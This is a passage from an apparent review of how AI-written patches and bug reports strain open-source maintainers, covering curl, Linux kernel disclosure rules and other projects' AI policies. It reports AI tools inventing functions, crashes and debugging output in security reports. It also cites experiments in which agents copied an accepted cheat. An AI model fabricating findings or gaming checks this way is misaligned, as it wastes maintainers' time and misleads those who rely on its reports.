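| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code in which several things happen at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version in all eight cases. The gap was widest for reorganised code, where tests can easily miss a small change in behaviour. But the kind of change mattered more than who had written it. For human-written code, willingness was 78 percentage points lower for security-sensitive code than for cleanup, while AI authorship lowered it by at most 33 points. The true effect of authorship may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

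Two-thirds of respondents wanted the automatic tests to pass before they reviewed an AI-written request in detail. Fifty-seven per cent wanted a clear description, and 42 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting a request off was a vague, AI-written description (65 per cent), followed by a very large, undivided change and missing tests (51 per cent each). Only 13 per cent said they left AI-written requests until last.

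Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers care about a change's scope, explanation, evidence and owner, and don't reject AI-written code as such. This is plausible, but the questions about conditions covered only AI-written code, so they can't show whether a missing owner would bother reviewers as much if a person had written the patch.

If a newcomer seemed to be submitting unchecked AI output, 56 per cent of respondents would ask them to show that they understood the change before reviewing it. Only 13 per cent would close a request that looked like unmodified AI output. When judging a newcomer's credibility, 82 per cent gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first comments, though an LLM can write one too. An active GitHub profile carried a lot of weight with 23 per cent, so if reviewers behave as they say, the Kai Gritun account gained little from its merged patches.

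The respondents were volunteers, so these percentages may not hold for reviewers in general, let alone for the maintainers of critical libraries.

### What 3,100 published opinions can establish

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, filtered out the irrelevant ones and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An LLM labelled the arguments in each document, reading it once neutrally, once for signs of harm and once for signs of benefit. The researchers then used these labels to map, largely by hand, how practitioners believe different factors affect each other.

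Some of the writers thought people no longer need to review code, while others thought human review matters more than ever. Many started from the observation that agents produce code faster than people can read it. One wrote that an engineer who reviews 200 AI-written requests in a single work cycle is "skimming, not reading". Several thought that polished code makes reviewers less careful, but others said they had become more suspicious and now read every line. Some said AI reviewers catch real defects, and others said they catch style issues and miss race conditions.

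The 3,100 documents are a collection of opinions, so they can't show how common any of these experiences is. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write more than other people, and an AI may have written some of the documents. If 500 documents mentioned skimming, that would not mean that a sixth of reviewers skim. Agarwal and colleagues therefore present their map as a theory for others to test.

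Agarwal and colleagues also counted reviews on GitHub, with a more encouraging result. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the human level of about 14 per cent. However, for 40 per cent of agents' requests, the only person who had examined the code was the developer who had used the agent, compared with 21.5 per cent for human requests. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less over time.

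These counts measure whether a review took place, but oversight could weaken in other ways. Reviewers may have too little time, projects may accept code that nobody understands well, or too few beginners may be learning to review. These problems need different remedies. Limiting submissions, for example, would give reviewers more time but wouldn't train new ones.

### curl's reports, from invented bugs to real ones

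The curl project began paying for reports of security bugs in 2019. By 2025 it was getting many that an AI had made up. Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, examines one in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function described as faulty did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging output was invented.

In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg told the Swedish electronics site etn.se that curl had to slow the flood of bug reports "in order not to drown" (*cURL removes bug bounties*). The project stopped paying bounties at the end of that month, which Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project's official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to "make up 'problems' in bad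 faith". But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a service for handling them, to GitHub. It moved them back in February, and in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) admitted that leaving HackerOne had been a mistake.

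The reports then improved, and by October Stenberg no longer called them slop, because they were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". People who object to AI had been telling him to ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. Some of curl's developers also sell support for it, so their contracts require them to fix such bugs.

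Better reports did not reduce maintainers' work. In the talk, Stenberg said that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that the better ones take longer. The AI tools are good at finding bugs but poor at judging whether a bug is a security problem, so a maintainer has to decide. Several people may also run the same tool and report the same bug.

In mid-October curl received about 10 new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took only two hours, that would be 20 hours of work a day before anyone wrote new code. Stenberg spent most of the week on the reports, and by the end curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

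In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded. From 26 October, the project therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90 per cent of submissions over the previous few years had been below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports, but they can also run the same AI tools, so keeping minor bugs secret probably protects users less than it used to.

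AI-assisted patches were also increasing. Stenberg did not mind good ones, but many came with long AI-written explanations, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were sending. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a single automated email on 5 November listing 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. It came from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, which curl had signed up for. The service rated one vulnerability as medium severity and 44 as low, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Many of the findings came with a suggested patch. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the problems anyway.

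Greg Kroah-Hartman saw a similar change in the Linux kernel. AI Beat's *Something Happened a Month Ago* reports that he told KubeCon Europe, a conference on cloud software, in early 2026 that AI-generated kernel patches had gone almost overnight from obvious garbage to about two-thirds correct, and that nobody could explain why. The figure is a rough estimate, but both projects noticed the improvement, so better AI tools probably account for more of it than the end of curl's bounty does. Maintainers can quickly reject patches that are obviously garbage, but they have to read them all when two-thirds are correct.

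### Too little time

On 10 November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, the memory-management developer who had argued against Andrew Morton's rule on AI reviews, gave up several reviewing roles in the Linux kernel. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026) lists among them the roles for core memory management, the code that frees memory when it runs short, and the related Rust code. Stoakes would keep reviewing the areas he maintained. In his announcement, quoted in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, he blamed "the current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series".

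Stoakes said AI slop was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Nobody can check that figure, because many contributors don't disclose using AI, and Stoakes was judging by how the patches looked. But other memory-management developers, including Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, supported him, and several agreed that the workload was no longer sustainable.

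AI is not the only cause. In September 2025 Morton was already holding back memory-management patches so that reviewers could catch up. The subsystem later improved its review coverage by adding maintainers and reviewers, but losing an experienced one works against that by leaving more patches for each of the others.

Stoakes at least stopped openly, so the other developers know they need to cover those areas. If he had kept the roles and skimmed the patches, his Reviewed-by lines would have looked the same as before.

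The maintainers of the Linux kernel's code for 64-bit Arm processors said that dealing with AI-generated patches had "slowed us down a little on the feature side", and they postponed some features planned for Linux 7.2, according to Phoronix's *AI/LLM Patch Craziness Having An Impact On ARM64 Linux Kernel Development*.

Arguments about AI take up time too. On 27 November Emmanuele Bassi announced a break from GNOME, a desktop environment used on many Linux systems. Bassi was the lead or only developer of several of its components, including the JSON library json-glib, and asked for new maintainers to take them over, according to *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME* (yorshka, 2026).

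Bassi (2026) wrote in *Exit Music for a Film* that GNOME had been receiving careless AI-written bug reports and patches all year. The security reports were worse, he said, and all came from people hoping for publicity. But he says he left because of what happened after he proposed a default AI policy for GNOME's projects. He had expected most of the objections, though he was surprised when the acting head of the GNOME Foundation said he should first have consulted the advisory board, whose members put resources into GNOME and might move them elsewhere.

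Bassi dislikes LLMs in general, so he may judge AI-assisted reports more harshly than Stenberg does. Stenberg uses "slop" to mean reports that are wrong, while Bassi uses it for work by people who don't care about the project, whether or not the work is correct.

### Too little understanding of accepted code

In March 2026, Jonathan Corbet wrote about the newcomer who went silent after reviewers questioned a large set of AI-written documentation. He was mainly worried about what would happen after such work was merged. He argued that people who submit code they did not write and probably don't understand may be unable to maintain it, and may not care enough to try. In reply, another developer described a contributor who did respond when asked whether the code in a patch even existed in the package, but with the sort of gushing apology that LLMs produce.

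LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* reports that most of the kernel's AI-assisted patches come from people the community did not know before. Maintainers have little idea whether these people will still be around in a year. If they leave, whoever maintains that part of the kernel will have to fix the code, perhaps without knowing why its author wrote it that way.

Stoakes replied to Corbet that the memory-management subsystem would accept such work if the maintainers of its individual parts didn't push back. He also found it hard to accuse anybody of using AI, because they could deny it and he did not want "a witch trial". In April, Hildenbrand (2026) proposed in *docs/mm* that the subsystem state outright that it did not want LLM-generated documentation.

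Agarwal and colleagues call the gap between the code a team has and the code it understands "comprehension debt". According to the opinions they collected, it grows when reviewers skim a change, and also when they check its overall design carefully but leave the individual lines to an AI reviewer. The team may not notice the gap until something breaks and nobody knows how that part works.

Poor code can also spread once a project accepts it. Javad Rahmatzadeh, who spends nearly six hours a day reviewing extensions for GNOME, noticed "unnecessary lines and bad practices" in AI-generated submissions. Linux Magazine's *Gnome Says No to AI-Generated Extensions* reports that a bad practice in one extension can turn up in others. In Vaid's experiments, agents similarly copied a cheat they had seen the project accept.

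There is less direct evidence of this problem than of the lack of time. None of these maintainers reports merging code they didn't understand, but few people would admit it publicly. Researchers could test for the problem by asking maintainers to explain a random selection of changes, some AI-written and some not, six months after merging them.

### Fewer beginners learning to review

People usually learn to review code by having somebody more experienced criticise code they wrote. Some reviewers now put less effort into that criticism. Rahman and colleagues received usable answers from 195 people about how AI had changed their communication, and 54 of them described reviews of AI-written code as blunter or less like teaching. One respondent had stopped writing "long educational comments" on requests that looked like unmodified AI output, but still helped newcomers who showed that they understood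 the change.

That makes sense for the reviewer, since someone who will just paste an explanation into a chatbot won't learn from it. But reviewers can't always tell who will do that, and a beginner who used AI and wanted to learn may get a checklist instead of an explanation. In an older study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30 per cent of people whose pull requests weren't accepted said the experience discouraged them. They also cite Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that AI-generated contributions had lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors by 18 per cent. Some of those contributors may have been sending bad AI-written code, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean projects are losing promising beginners.

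Beginners may also learn less if an AI does the easy tasks for them. One developer who replied to Corbet had seen trivial patches with an Assisted-by line and wondered, "Couldn't you have done this yourself and learned something in the process?" The kernel's staging area, where many beginners start, has a rule meant to protect this kind of practice.

The kernel has plenty of newcomers, and AI may help some of them learn faster. But becoming a trusted reviewer takes years, so nobody will know for some time how many of them will succeed. If few do, the kernel will be short of reviewers long after the current rush of patches has ended.

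### How AI has helped maintainers

Despite his complaints, Stoakes, writing as ljs, called AI a potentially "huge force multiplier" if an expert checks the output, people accept the tool's limits and everybody is honest about using it. He saw little value in having it write patches like the ones he was complaining about, and more in having it review code and find bugs. In the survey, 18 of the 200 people who described a change in how they review said they used AI to help, often to catch routine mistakes so that they could concentrate on the design.

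AI has also led developers to write down things they used to keep in their heads. Much kernel code depends on undocumented rules, such as which lock a function's caller must already hold. Ted Ts'o found that the review prompts Chris Mason had written for AI models recorded some of these rules for the first time, according to an email thread that Stoakes quotes. People can also read the prompts, which should help maintainers review unfamiliar patches.

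The clearest benefit is the number of old bugs that AI has found. Curl's thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were in code that people had examined closely for years. Within GNOME, Catanzaro's *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* asked projects that refuse AI-written code to keep accepting bug reports that people had prepared with AI. They can still refuse all AI-written code, because a maintainer who confirms the bug can write the fix.

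Linus Torvalds said the worst of the "patchpocalypse" might be over, according to a 9 November report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He was encouraged by the progress on BPF. Stoakes gave up his reviewing roles on 10 November. Torvalds mostly receives patches that other maintainers have already accepted, while Stoakes had been reading the ones that were never accepted.

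## The Linux kernel's disclosure rule, 2025 to 2026

Stoakes had to guess how many of the patches he saw were AI-written, because contributors often didn't tell him. From February 2026, the kernel's documentation included a request that they do so. In October, senior maintainers agreed at a meeting to drop the request. Kernel developers debate on public mailing lists, so anyone can read the discussion of the rule, from the first proposals to the reasons for dropping it.

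### The proposals of 2025

In the summer of 2025, after the community learned that an LLM had written one of Sasha Levin's patches, two developers proposed ways to label such patches, as Corbet reported. David Alan Gilbert wanted a Generated-by line for any tool that had produced a patch, including older ones such as Coccinelle. Levin wanted to use the existing Co-developed-by line, which normally credits a second author, and tried it on a real patch. David Hildenbrand suggested that Assisted-by would suit a tool better.

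Supporters wanted the label for different reasons. Kees Cook thought it would help if developers ever needed to find every patch a particular tool had made. Steve Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart thought a standard line would help trace copyright problems. Mark Brown expected people to use LLMs whatever the rules were, and preferred to encourage them to be open about it so reviewers could take it into account.

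Konstantin Ryabitsev thought the information belonged in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches and does not become part of the kernel's permanent history. Jakub Kicinski agreed that it mattered only during review and said putting it in the history was free advertising for the tools. Most of the others wanted the line in the patch itself.

The maintainers did not settle how much AI help a contributor must disclose. Levin asked whether the rule would cover code completion, where an editor suggests the rest of a line. Rostedt suggested the test "if AI creates any algorithm for you then it must be disclosed".

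At the same time, Hansen was drafting a second document, *Documentation: Provide guidelines for kernel development tools*, which set out what the community expected of people who used any tool, old or new. Hansen said it contained no new rules and summed it up as "show your work" and make the contribution easy to review. Linus Torvalds liked the general approach. In November 2025 he wrote that the rule should not treat AI as special, and that anyone who sent a patch made with a tool should say so and explain how they had used it.

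### The text that shipped in Linux 7.0

The Maintainers Summit, a small annual meeting of leading kernel developers, discussed the question in Tokyo in December 2025. Levin reported some consensus that a human must be accountable for every patch, according to the opening of LWN's account, which Lifeboat reposted as *Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development*. Levin promised to write something down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

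Levin's first draft put the guidance in the kernel's README, which newcomers are supposed to read first. On 23 December 2025, Levin moved it to its own file (*docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*) and left a notice in the README instructing AI models to read the new file before contributing. Torvalds merged the change on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. The guidance barred AI agents from signing off patches and made the human submitter fully responsible for the code. It also called for an Assisted-by line naming the AI tool and exact model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse".

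The stated purpose of the Assisted-by line, to help track AI's changing role in kernel development, was rather vague. The kernel's main guide for contributors was firmer. It said they needed to add the line and that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

For the first several weeks, contributors who added the disclosure line got a warning from checkpatch, the script that checks a patch's style, because nobody had updated the script to recognise it. Bart Van Assche pointed out in March that the script was complaining about a line the documentation asked for. Wentland (2026) supplied a fix in *scripts/checkpatch*, and Corbet wanted it merged quickly because "we *do* want people using that tag".

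### From a model's name to "LLM"

On 1 July 2026, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the tool and model names in the attribution line with "LLM". He argued that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave developers little or no useful information. The next day, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Jeff Layton proposed removing the line altogether. His reasons were that many people didn't add it, that it advertised products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

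The advertising complaint was the easiest to deal with. Even Greg Kroah-Hartman, who wanted to keep the line, said he didn't care if contributors made up a name, because he only wanted to know that somebody had used an LLM. Ted Ts'o added that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. By 3 July Pinchart could not think of anyone in the discussion who wanted to keep the names.

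Corbet, who maintains the documentation, was still nervous about applying Brauner's change. On 22 July he wrote that setting such a policy wasn't his role and asked whether there was a real consensus. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before accepting them, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy", and asked whether the simpler wording would stop this. Any count of Assisted-by lines in the kernel's history therefore misses some contributors who followed the rule.

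By 10 August the Linux kernel documentation for the next version asked for "Assisted-by: LLM" and included a new procedure for AI assistants looking for bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a program that triggers it. It must then write a fix, test it and state plainly what it could not test. It must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. Unlike the disclosure line, this procedure could save maintainers work even if they never learned an AI was involved, because they would receive a tested fix instead of an unverified report.

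The new wording had a drawback that got little attention. Cook and Rostedt had wanted to trace patches to a particular tool, which the word "LLM" doesn't allow. If researchers discovered that somebody had corrupted one model's training data to make the model write flawed code, developers would have to search every patch marked "LLM", whereas the original line would at least have let them find the patches whose authors had named that model.

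### Whether the line helped reviewers

Kroah-Hartman said he reviewed a patch differently if he knew that an LLM had helped with it, and that the disclosure line was already useful in his subsystems. Pinchart used the same information to decide how to review a patch and how soon. He needed it when the patch arrived, but not in a special format.

Stoakes supported disclosure because accusing a contributor of using an LLM can cause offence, and the conversation is easier to start if the contributor has already disclosed it. He conceded that the line was far from perfect, but rejected the idea that a rule is worthless because some people break it, since some people break every kernel rule.

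Layton was right that the absence of a disclosure line meant little. Suppose that LLMs help write 40 of every 100 patches, and that 10 of those 40 carry the line. A reviewer who sees the line knows that an LLM was involved, so Stoakes was right that it helped where it appeared. Of the 90 patches without the line, 30 are AI-assisted, or one in three, which is not much lower than the 40 per cent for all patches.

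The line also didn't show how much an LLM had done. In the discussion, Boris Burkov listed seven levels of LLM help, from asking for a complete patch in one go down to reading the AI summary above search results. He added the line if an LLM had written the code, whether or not he had then checked every word of it, and left it out if he had used one only to explore designs, find a bug or review his own work. Stoakes agreed with that boundary. But a patch that nobody had checked would then carry the same disclosure as one its submitter had read line by line, even though the two are very different to review.

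Hildenbrand therefore wanted a short note on what the LLM had done, such as translating the commit message or generating test cases. His last example of such a note was "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev had already set up his own AI agent to add such notes and found it easy. Most people in the discussion agreed that the most useful thing to know was how a contributor had used the LLM, but the wording added to the documentation in August didn't include a request for this information.

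### The penalty for honesty

Vlastimil Babka, a memory-management developer, argued that nobody could enforce the rule. A contributor who leaves out the disclosure line can deny using an LLM, and a maintainer who recognises the style has no proof. Babka thought this had probably happened in memory management already. If disclosure makes reviewers warier, contributors who obey the rule are penalised for it, so they will stop disclosing. He preferred to let maintainers put aside whatever looked like slop to them without feeling they were neglecting their duties.

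Krzysztof Kozlowski thought AI slop would never carry the disclosure line, while seeing the line on a reasonable patch made him suspicious for no good reason. Whether he trusted a contributor did not depend on the tool they had used. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also said they were stricter with AI-written code, though an experiment with 385 people found no clear effect of the AI label on their decisions. Contributors who expect a stricter review may hide their use of AI even if disclosing it would not have changed the review.

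Pinchart replied that hiding LLM use also has consequences. Kernel development depends on trust, he argued, and maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them will expect more from that person or turn them away. He acknowledged that he might sound naive, but hoped that the vast majority of contributors who knew the rule would follow it. He added that people who claim LLMs make them so much faster could surely accept a slightly slower review.

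To compare the two penalties, suppose that disclosure delays a patch by a week and that a contributor caught hiding LLM use loses ten weeks winning back the maintainer's trust. Hiding it then saves time on average only if maintainers catch fewer than one case in ten. Babka argued that they can hardly ever be certain they have caught one. Pinchart's argument would be stronger in a small subsystem, where the same people work together for years and maintainers who ask about a patch soon learn whether its author understands it.

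In January 2026, Torvalds told Stoakes, who wanted the documentation to deal with AI slop, that people who send slop won't label it. "The documentation is for good actors," he wrote. That may be true, but good actors may not follow a rule either if they see some risk and no benefit in it.

### Tracing faults and copyright

A permanent disclosure line in the kernel's history could help someone find out, after the review, whether AI-assisted patches cause more bugs. Stoakes gave this as one reason to keep the line, though he called the data incomplete.

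When Linux 7.0 came out, only 31 commits had the disclosure line, too few to learn anything from. By the seventh test version of Linux 7.3, 1,884 had it. If 5 per cent of ordinary commits later need a fix, about 94 of those 1,884 would need one at the same rate. Twice that rate would mean about 188, a difference far too large to be chance, and even a rate of 7 per cent would stand out. The comparison would be imperfect, because many commits without the line would also be AI-assisted, and the people who add it would probably be more careful than average. But the maintainers decided to drop the line when it had only just become common enough for a useful study.

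A month before that decision, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel already had a disclosure line that could show how far AI was responsible for the unusual size of a test version. But so many people left the line out that it could have given only a minimum estimate of AI's role.

The copyright argument for the line is weaker. Kozlowski asked whether developers would really go back through the history and remove every patch carrying the line if a court ruled that code from a certain model infringed copyright. They could at least start by examining those patches, but they would miss the undisclosed ones, and since August they could not have told which model was involved.

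LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, raises a different copyright problem. Under American guidance, people registering a work for copyright must disclose which parts an AI generated. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux are AI-generated, nobody will be able to enforce its licence in the United States. This overstates the problem, because most of the kernel is decades of human work, and the disclosure line never showed which parts of a patch an LLM had written. LPAR also complains, fairly, that people investigating a serious defect will find it harder to learn whether an LLM introduced it.

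### The decision in Prague

About 30 kernel developers attended the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, and spent much of the day discussing LLMs. LWN counted 18,533 changesets in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version, and about 10 per cent carried the disclosure line, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). At the summit Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors used LLMs. His guess was about people and may include those who only ask an LLM questions, so it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of patches should have had the line. But LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted work was much higher than 10 per cent.

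Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew it but did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using LLMs and worried that requiring a disclosure line might discourage people from using them. Few maintainers were asking about AI use, and Corbet said the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the line useful, but most people in the room thought it no longer was. Thomas Gleixner suggested, half-joking, a Not-assisted-by line instead, and Arnd Bergmann said that would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

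Ten per cent is poor compliance, but the share was rising quickly from 0.2 per cent in Linux 7.0. Many of the patches in that release must have been ready before Torvalds merged the rule in the same merge window. Some of the increase no doubt came from greater use of AI, and some perhaps from agents that read the documentation and added the line themselves. For about eight months, hardly anyone enforced the kernel's request, and at least one maintainer removed the evidence. That was a fair test of asking politely, but it shows little about what would have happened if maintainers had sent back patches they suspected and asked for an answer, as Kroah-Hartman proposed in July.

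Maintainers at the summit still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, according to the LWN report quoted by LPAR, but agreed that this information could go in the cover letter instead of the permanent record. Ryabitsev had suggested roughly this in 2025. A cover letter has room to explain what the LLM did, which is what most developers said they wanted. But it is harder to search for, as Stoakes had objected in July, and somebody investigating a bug two years later would have to find the original email.

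### Pinchart's objection and Torvalds's answer

On 9 October, Levin posted a patch to carry out the decision. Pinchart objected that even if the community couldn't force everyone to disclose their use of AI, it should still state its expectations and make clear what is acceptable, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026). Honest newcomers can follow a written rule, and maintainers can cite it, as Stoakes had done, when a contributor has misled them.

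Torvalds answered on 13 October that this had nothing to do with expectations and came from personal hang-ups. He told Pinchart to stop using compilers and submit his work in assembler, the low-level language that compilers produce, and to give up his text editor when writing commit messages. He wrote that the kernel would not have "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs (quoted in Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026). He expected people to do their best and understand what they were doing, and thought their choice of tools showed little about whether they did.

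This is a good argument against a ban, but the rule Levin was removing only asked people to say what they had used. The comparison with compilers is also loose, because reviewers read the developer's source code and never need to read the compiler's output, whereas with an LLM they review the tool's output itself. Coccinelle is a closer comparison, and its users customarily disclose it. Christoph Hellwig had pointed out in July that they put the actual script in the commit message, which can be quite useful to others. Torvalds had asked for the same sort of openness in November 2025.

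His argument about understanding was stronger. Whether a contributor discloses using an LLM doesn't show whether they understand the patch. A reviewer who can find that out by asking questions gains little from the disclosure line. It was most useful to a reviewer deciding whether a patch was worth the effort of asking.

### What still applies

On 16 October Levin's revised patch had the support of several prominent maintainers, including Kroah-Hartman, who had changed his mind since July. Linuxiac took care to distinguish it from a finished change, because nobody had merged it yet. Posch had written the day before that it seemed certain to go ahead. Whether it has gone in since then is unclear. Most of the policy stays the same either way:

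| Requirement | Documentation in August 2026 | With Levin's removal patch |
|---|---|---|
| No Signed-off-by line from an AI | Yes | Yes |
| A person reviews AI-generated code and takes full responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| "Assisted-by: LLM" in the patch | Yes | No |
| Disclosure under the general guidelines on generated content | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes from the separate document that Hansen began in 2025, which Levin's patch does not change. Pinchart noted in July that this document still clearly asks contributors to disclose their use of tools that generate code. A contributor who reads all the documentation will therefore still learn that maintainers want disclosure, but will no longer find an exact line to copy.

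### Stricter rules in parts of the kernel

In July, Brauner had suggested dropping the line for the whole kernel and letting each subsystem set its own requirements. Maintainers in two parts of the kernel favored stricter rules than the general policy.

The first concerned memory-management documentation. In April 2026 Hildenbrand proposed a notice saying that parts of the guide were missing and that new contributors should talk to the maintainers early. It said that LLM-generated documentation from people unfamiliar with the details "shifts the real work onto reviewers", and that maintainers would reject it "without further comment". Seven developers approved the proposal and Stoakes reviewed it. The notice did not exclude experts who use LLMs. Maintainers could apply it without proving who wrote a text, because a few mistakes would usually show that the contributor didn't know the subject.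 In that respect it was similar to Torvalds's principle.

Kroah-Hartman went further on 3 August with drivers/staging, the part of the kernel for drivers that are not yet good enough for the rest. *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (unclestephen, 2026) reports that, after a wave of LLM-generated patches, he announced he would automatically reject any more of them. His main reason was that maintainers deliberately leave many simple jobs in staging, such as tidying the style of old code, for beginners to practise on. He compared it to a gym. If tidy code were the goal, developers could have fixed it all with automatic tools.

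He made an exception for fixes to real security bugs. The contributor must test such a fix on the driver's hardware, describe the tests in detail and be ready to show that the bug happens and can affect a user. He estimates that at least a third of the problems current LLMs report are mistaken or lead to harmful changes. Requiring tests on real hardware should keep out most of these. It will also keep out some genuine fixes, because many staging drivers are for devices that few people own.

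The staging rule depends on spotting LLM-written patches, which Kroah-Hartman said was usually easy. He warned that he might treat deliberate concealment as an attempt to deceive the maintainers. Babka was much less confident that anyone could prove such a case. A five-line style fix offers few clues about who wrote it, and maintainers could reject a beginner's careful work because they mistake it for an LLM's. No one has published figures on how often maintainers miss LLM-written patches or wrongly reject human ones. The rule probably still does some good without reliable detection. Beginners who want to learn now know not to use an LLM for the exercise, and those who only want a patch in the kernel lose little by trying elsewhere.

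The idea behind staging may not last. According to the LWN report that LPAR quotes, Torvalds said in Prague that it was time to make it harder for newcomers to contribute code. Kroah-Hartman and others had spent years teaching them to contribute, and Torvalds thought they should stop.

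## Bans, limits and identity checks in other projects

Some other projects had already made it harder for newcomers to contribute when Torvalds said in Prague that it was time for Linux to do so. A few had stopped taking code from outsiders. Most projects with a written policy on AI still allow it, usually with conditions.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies for contributors in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbade it. These percentages exclude the roughly seven in eight popular repositories where the search found no policy.

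*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78 per cent allowed AI. The later study's higher figure may not mean that projects have become more lenient, because that study also searched the files that projects write to guide coding agents. A project with such a file is unlikely to ban agents.

*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that projects write these policies to protect maintainers' time, keep a person accountable, have meaningful conversations during review, avoid legal and quality problems, and leave newcomers a way to learn. Preventing deliberate sabotage isn't among those reasons, and most of the rules below would do little to stop it.

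| Project | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo (Linux distribution) | No content made with help from AI language tools | Approved April 2024 |
| NetBSD (operating system) | No LLM-generated code without the core team's written approval | Introduced May 2024 |
| QEMU (virtual machines) | No AI-generated content | Introduced June 2025; relaxation proposed May 2026 |
| Zig (programming language) | No AI contributions | In force September 2026 |
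| Rust (programming language) | LLM-generated changes only if disclosed, arranged beforehand and not critical | In force by October 2026 |
| LLVM (compiler tools) | AI allowed with a label; no agents acting without human approval | In force by October 2026 |
| Fedora (Linux distribution) | AI allowed; disclosure if a significant part is unchanged AI output | Approved 2025 |
| Debian (Linux distribution) | AI allowed; disclosure encouraged | Voted August 2026 |
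| GNOME (desktop environment) | No public use of LLMs unless a project sets its own rule | Proposed November 2026 |
| Ghostty (terminal program) | Pull requests only from people a maintainer has vouched for | In force by October 2026 |
| Ladybird (web browser) | Code changes only from maintainers | In force by October 2026 |

### Bans and the case for relaxing them

Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved* that Gentoo's council had approved its ban unanimously. The council can revisit the ban if somebody finds a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. The ban still seemed to stand in July 2026, when Debian developers drafting their own ban listed Gentoo's policy as a source. Gentoo's ban covers contributions to Gentoo itself, not the software it packages, so its users still get a Linux kernel with many AI-assisted patches.

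NetBSD's rule is mainly about copyright. The project presumes that LLM-generated code is "tainted", meaning that NetBSD can't be sure it is allowed to use the code.

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, argues that automated submissions lower the quality of the code and weaken the social ties between contributors, according to InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* notes that Zig has moved from GitHub to Codeberg, a hosting site that recently banned LLM-generated contributions in its terms of service.

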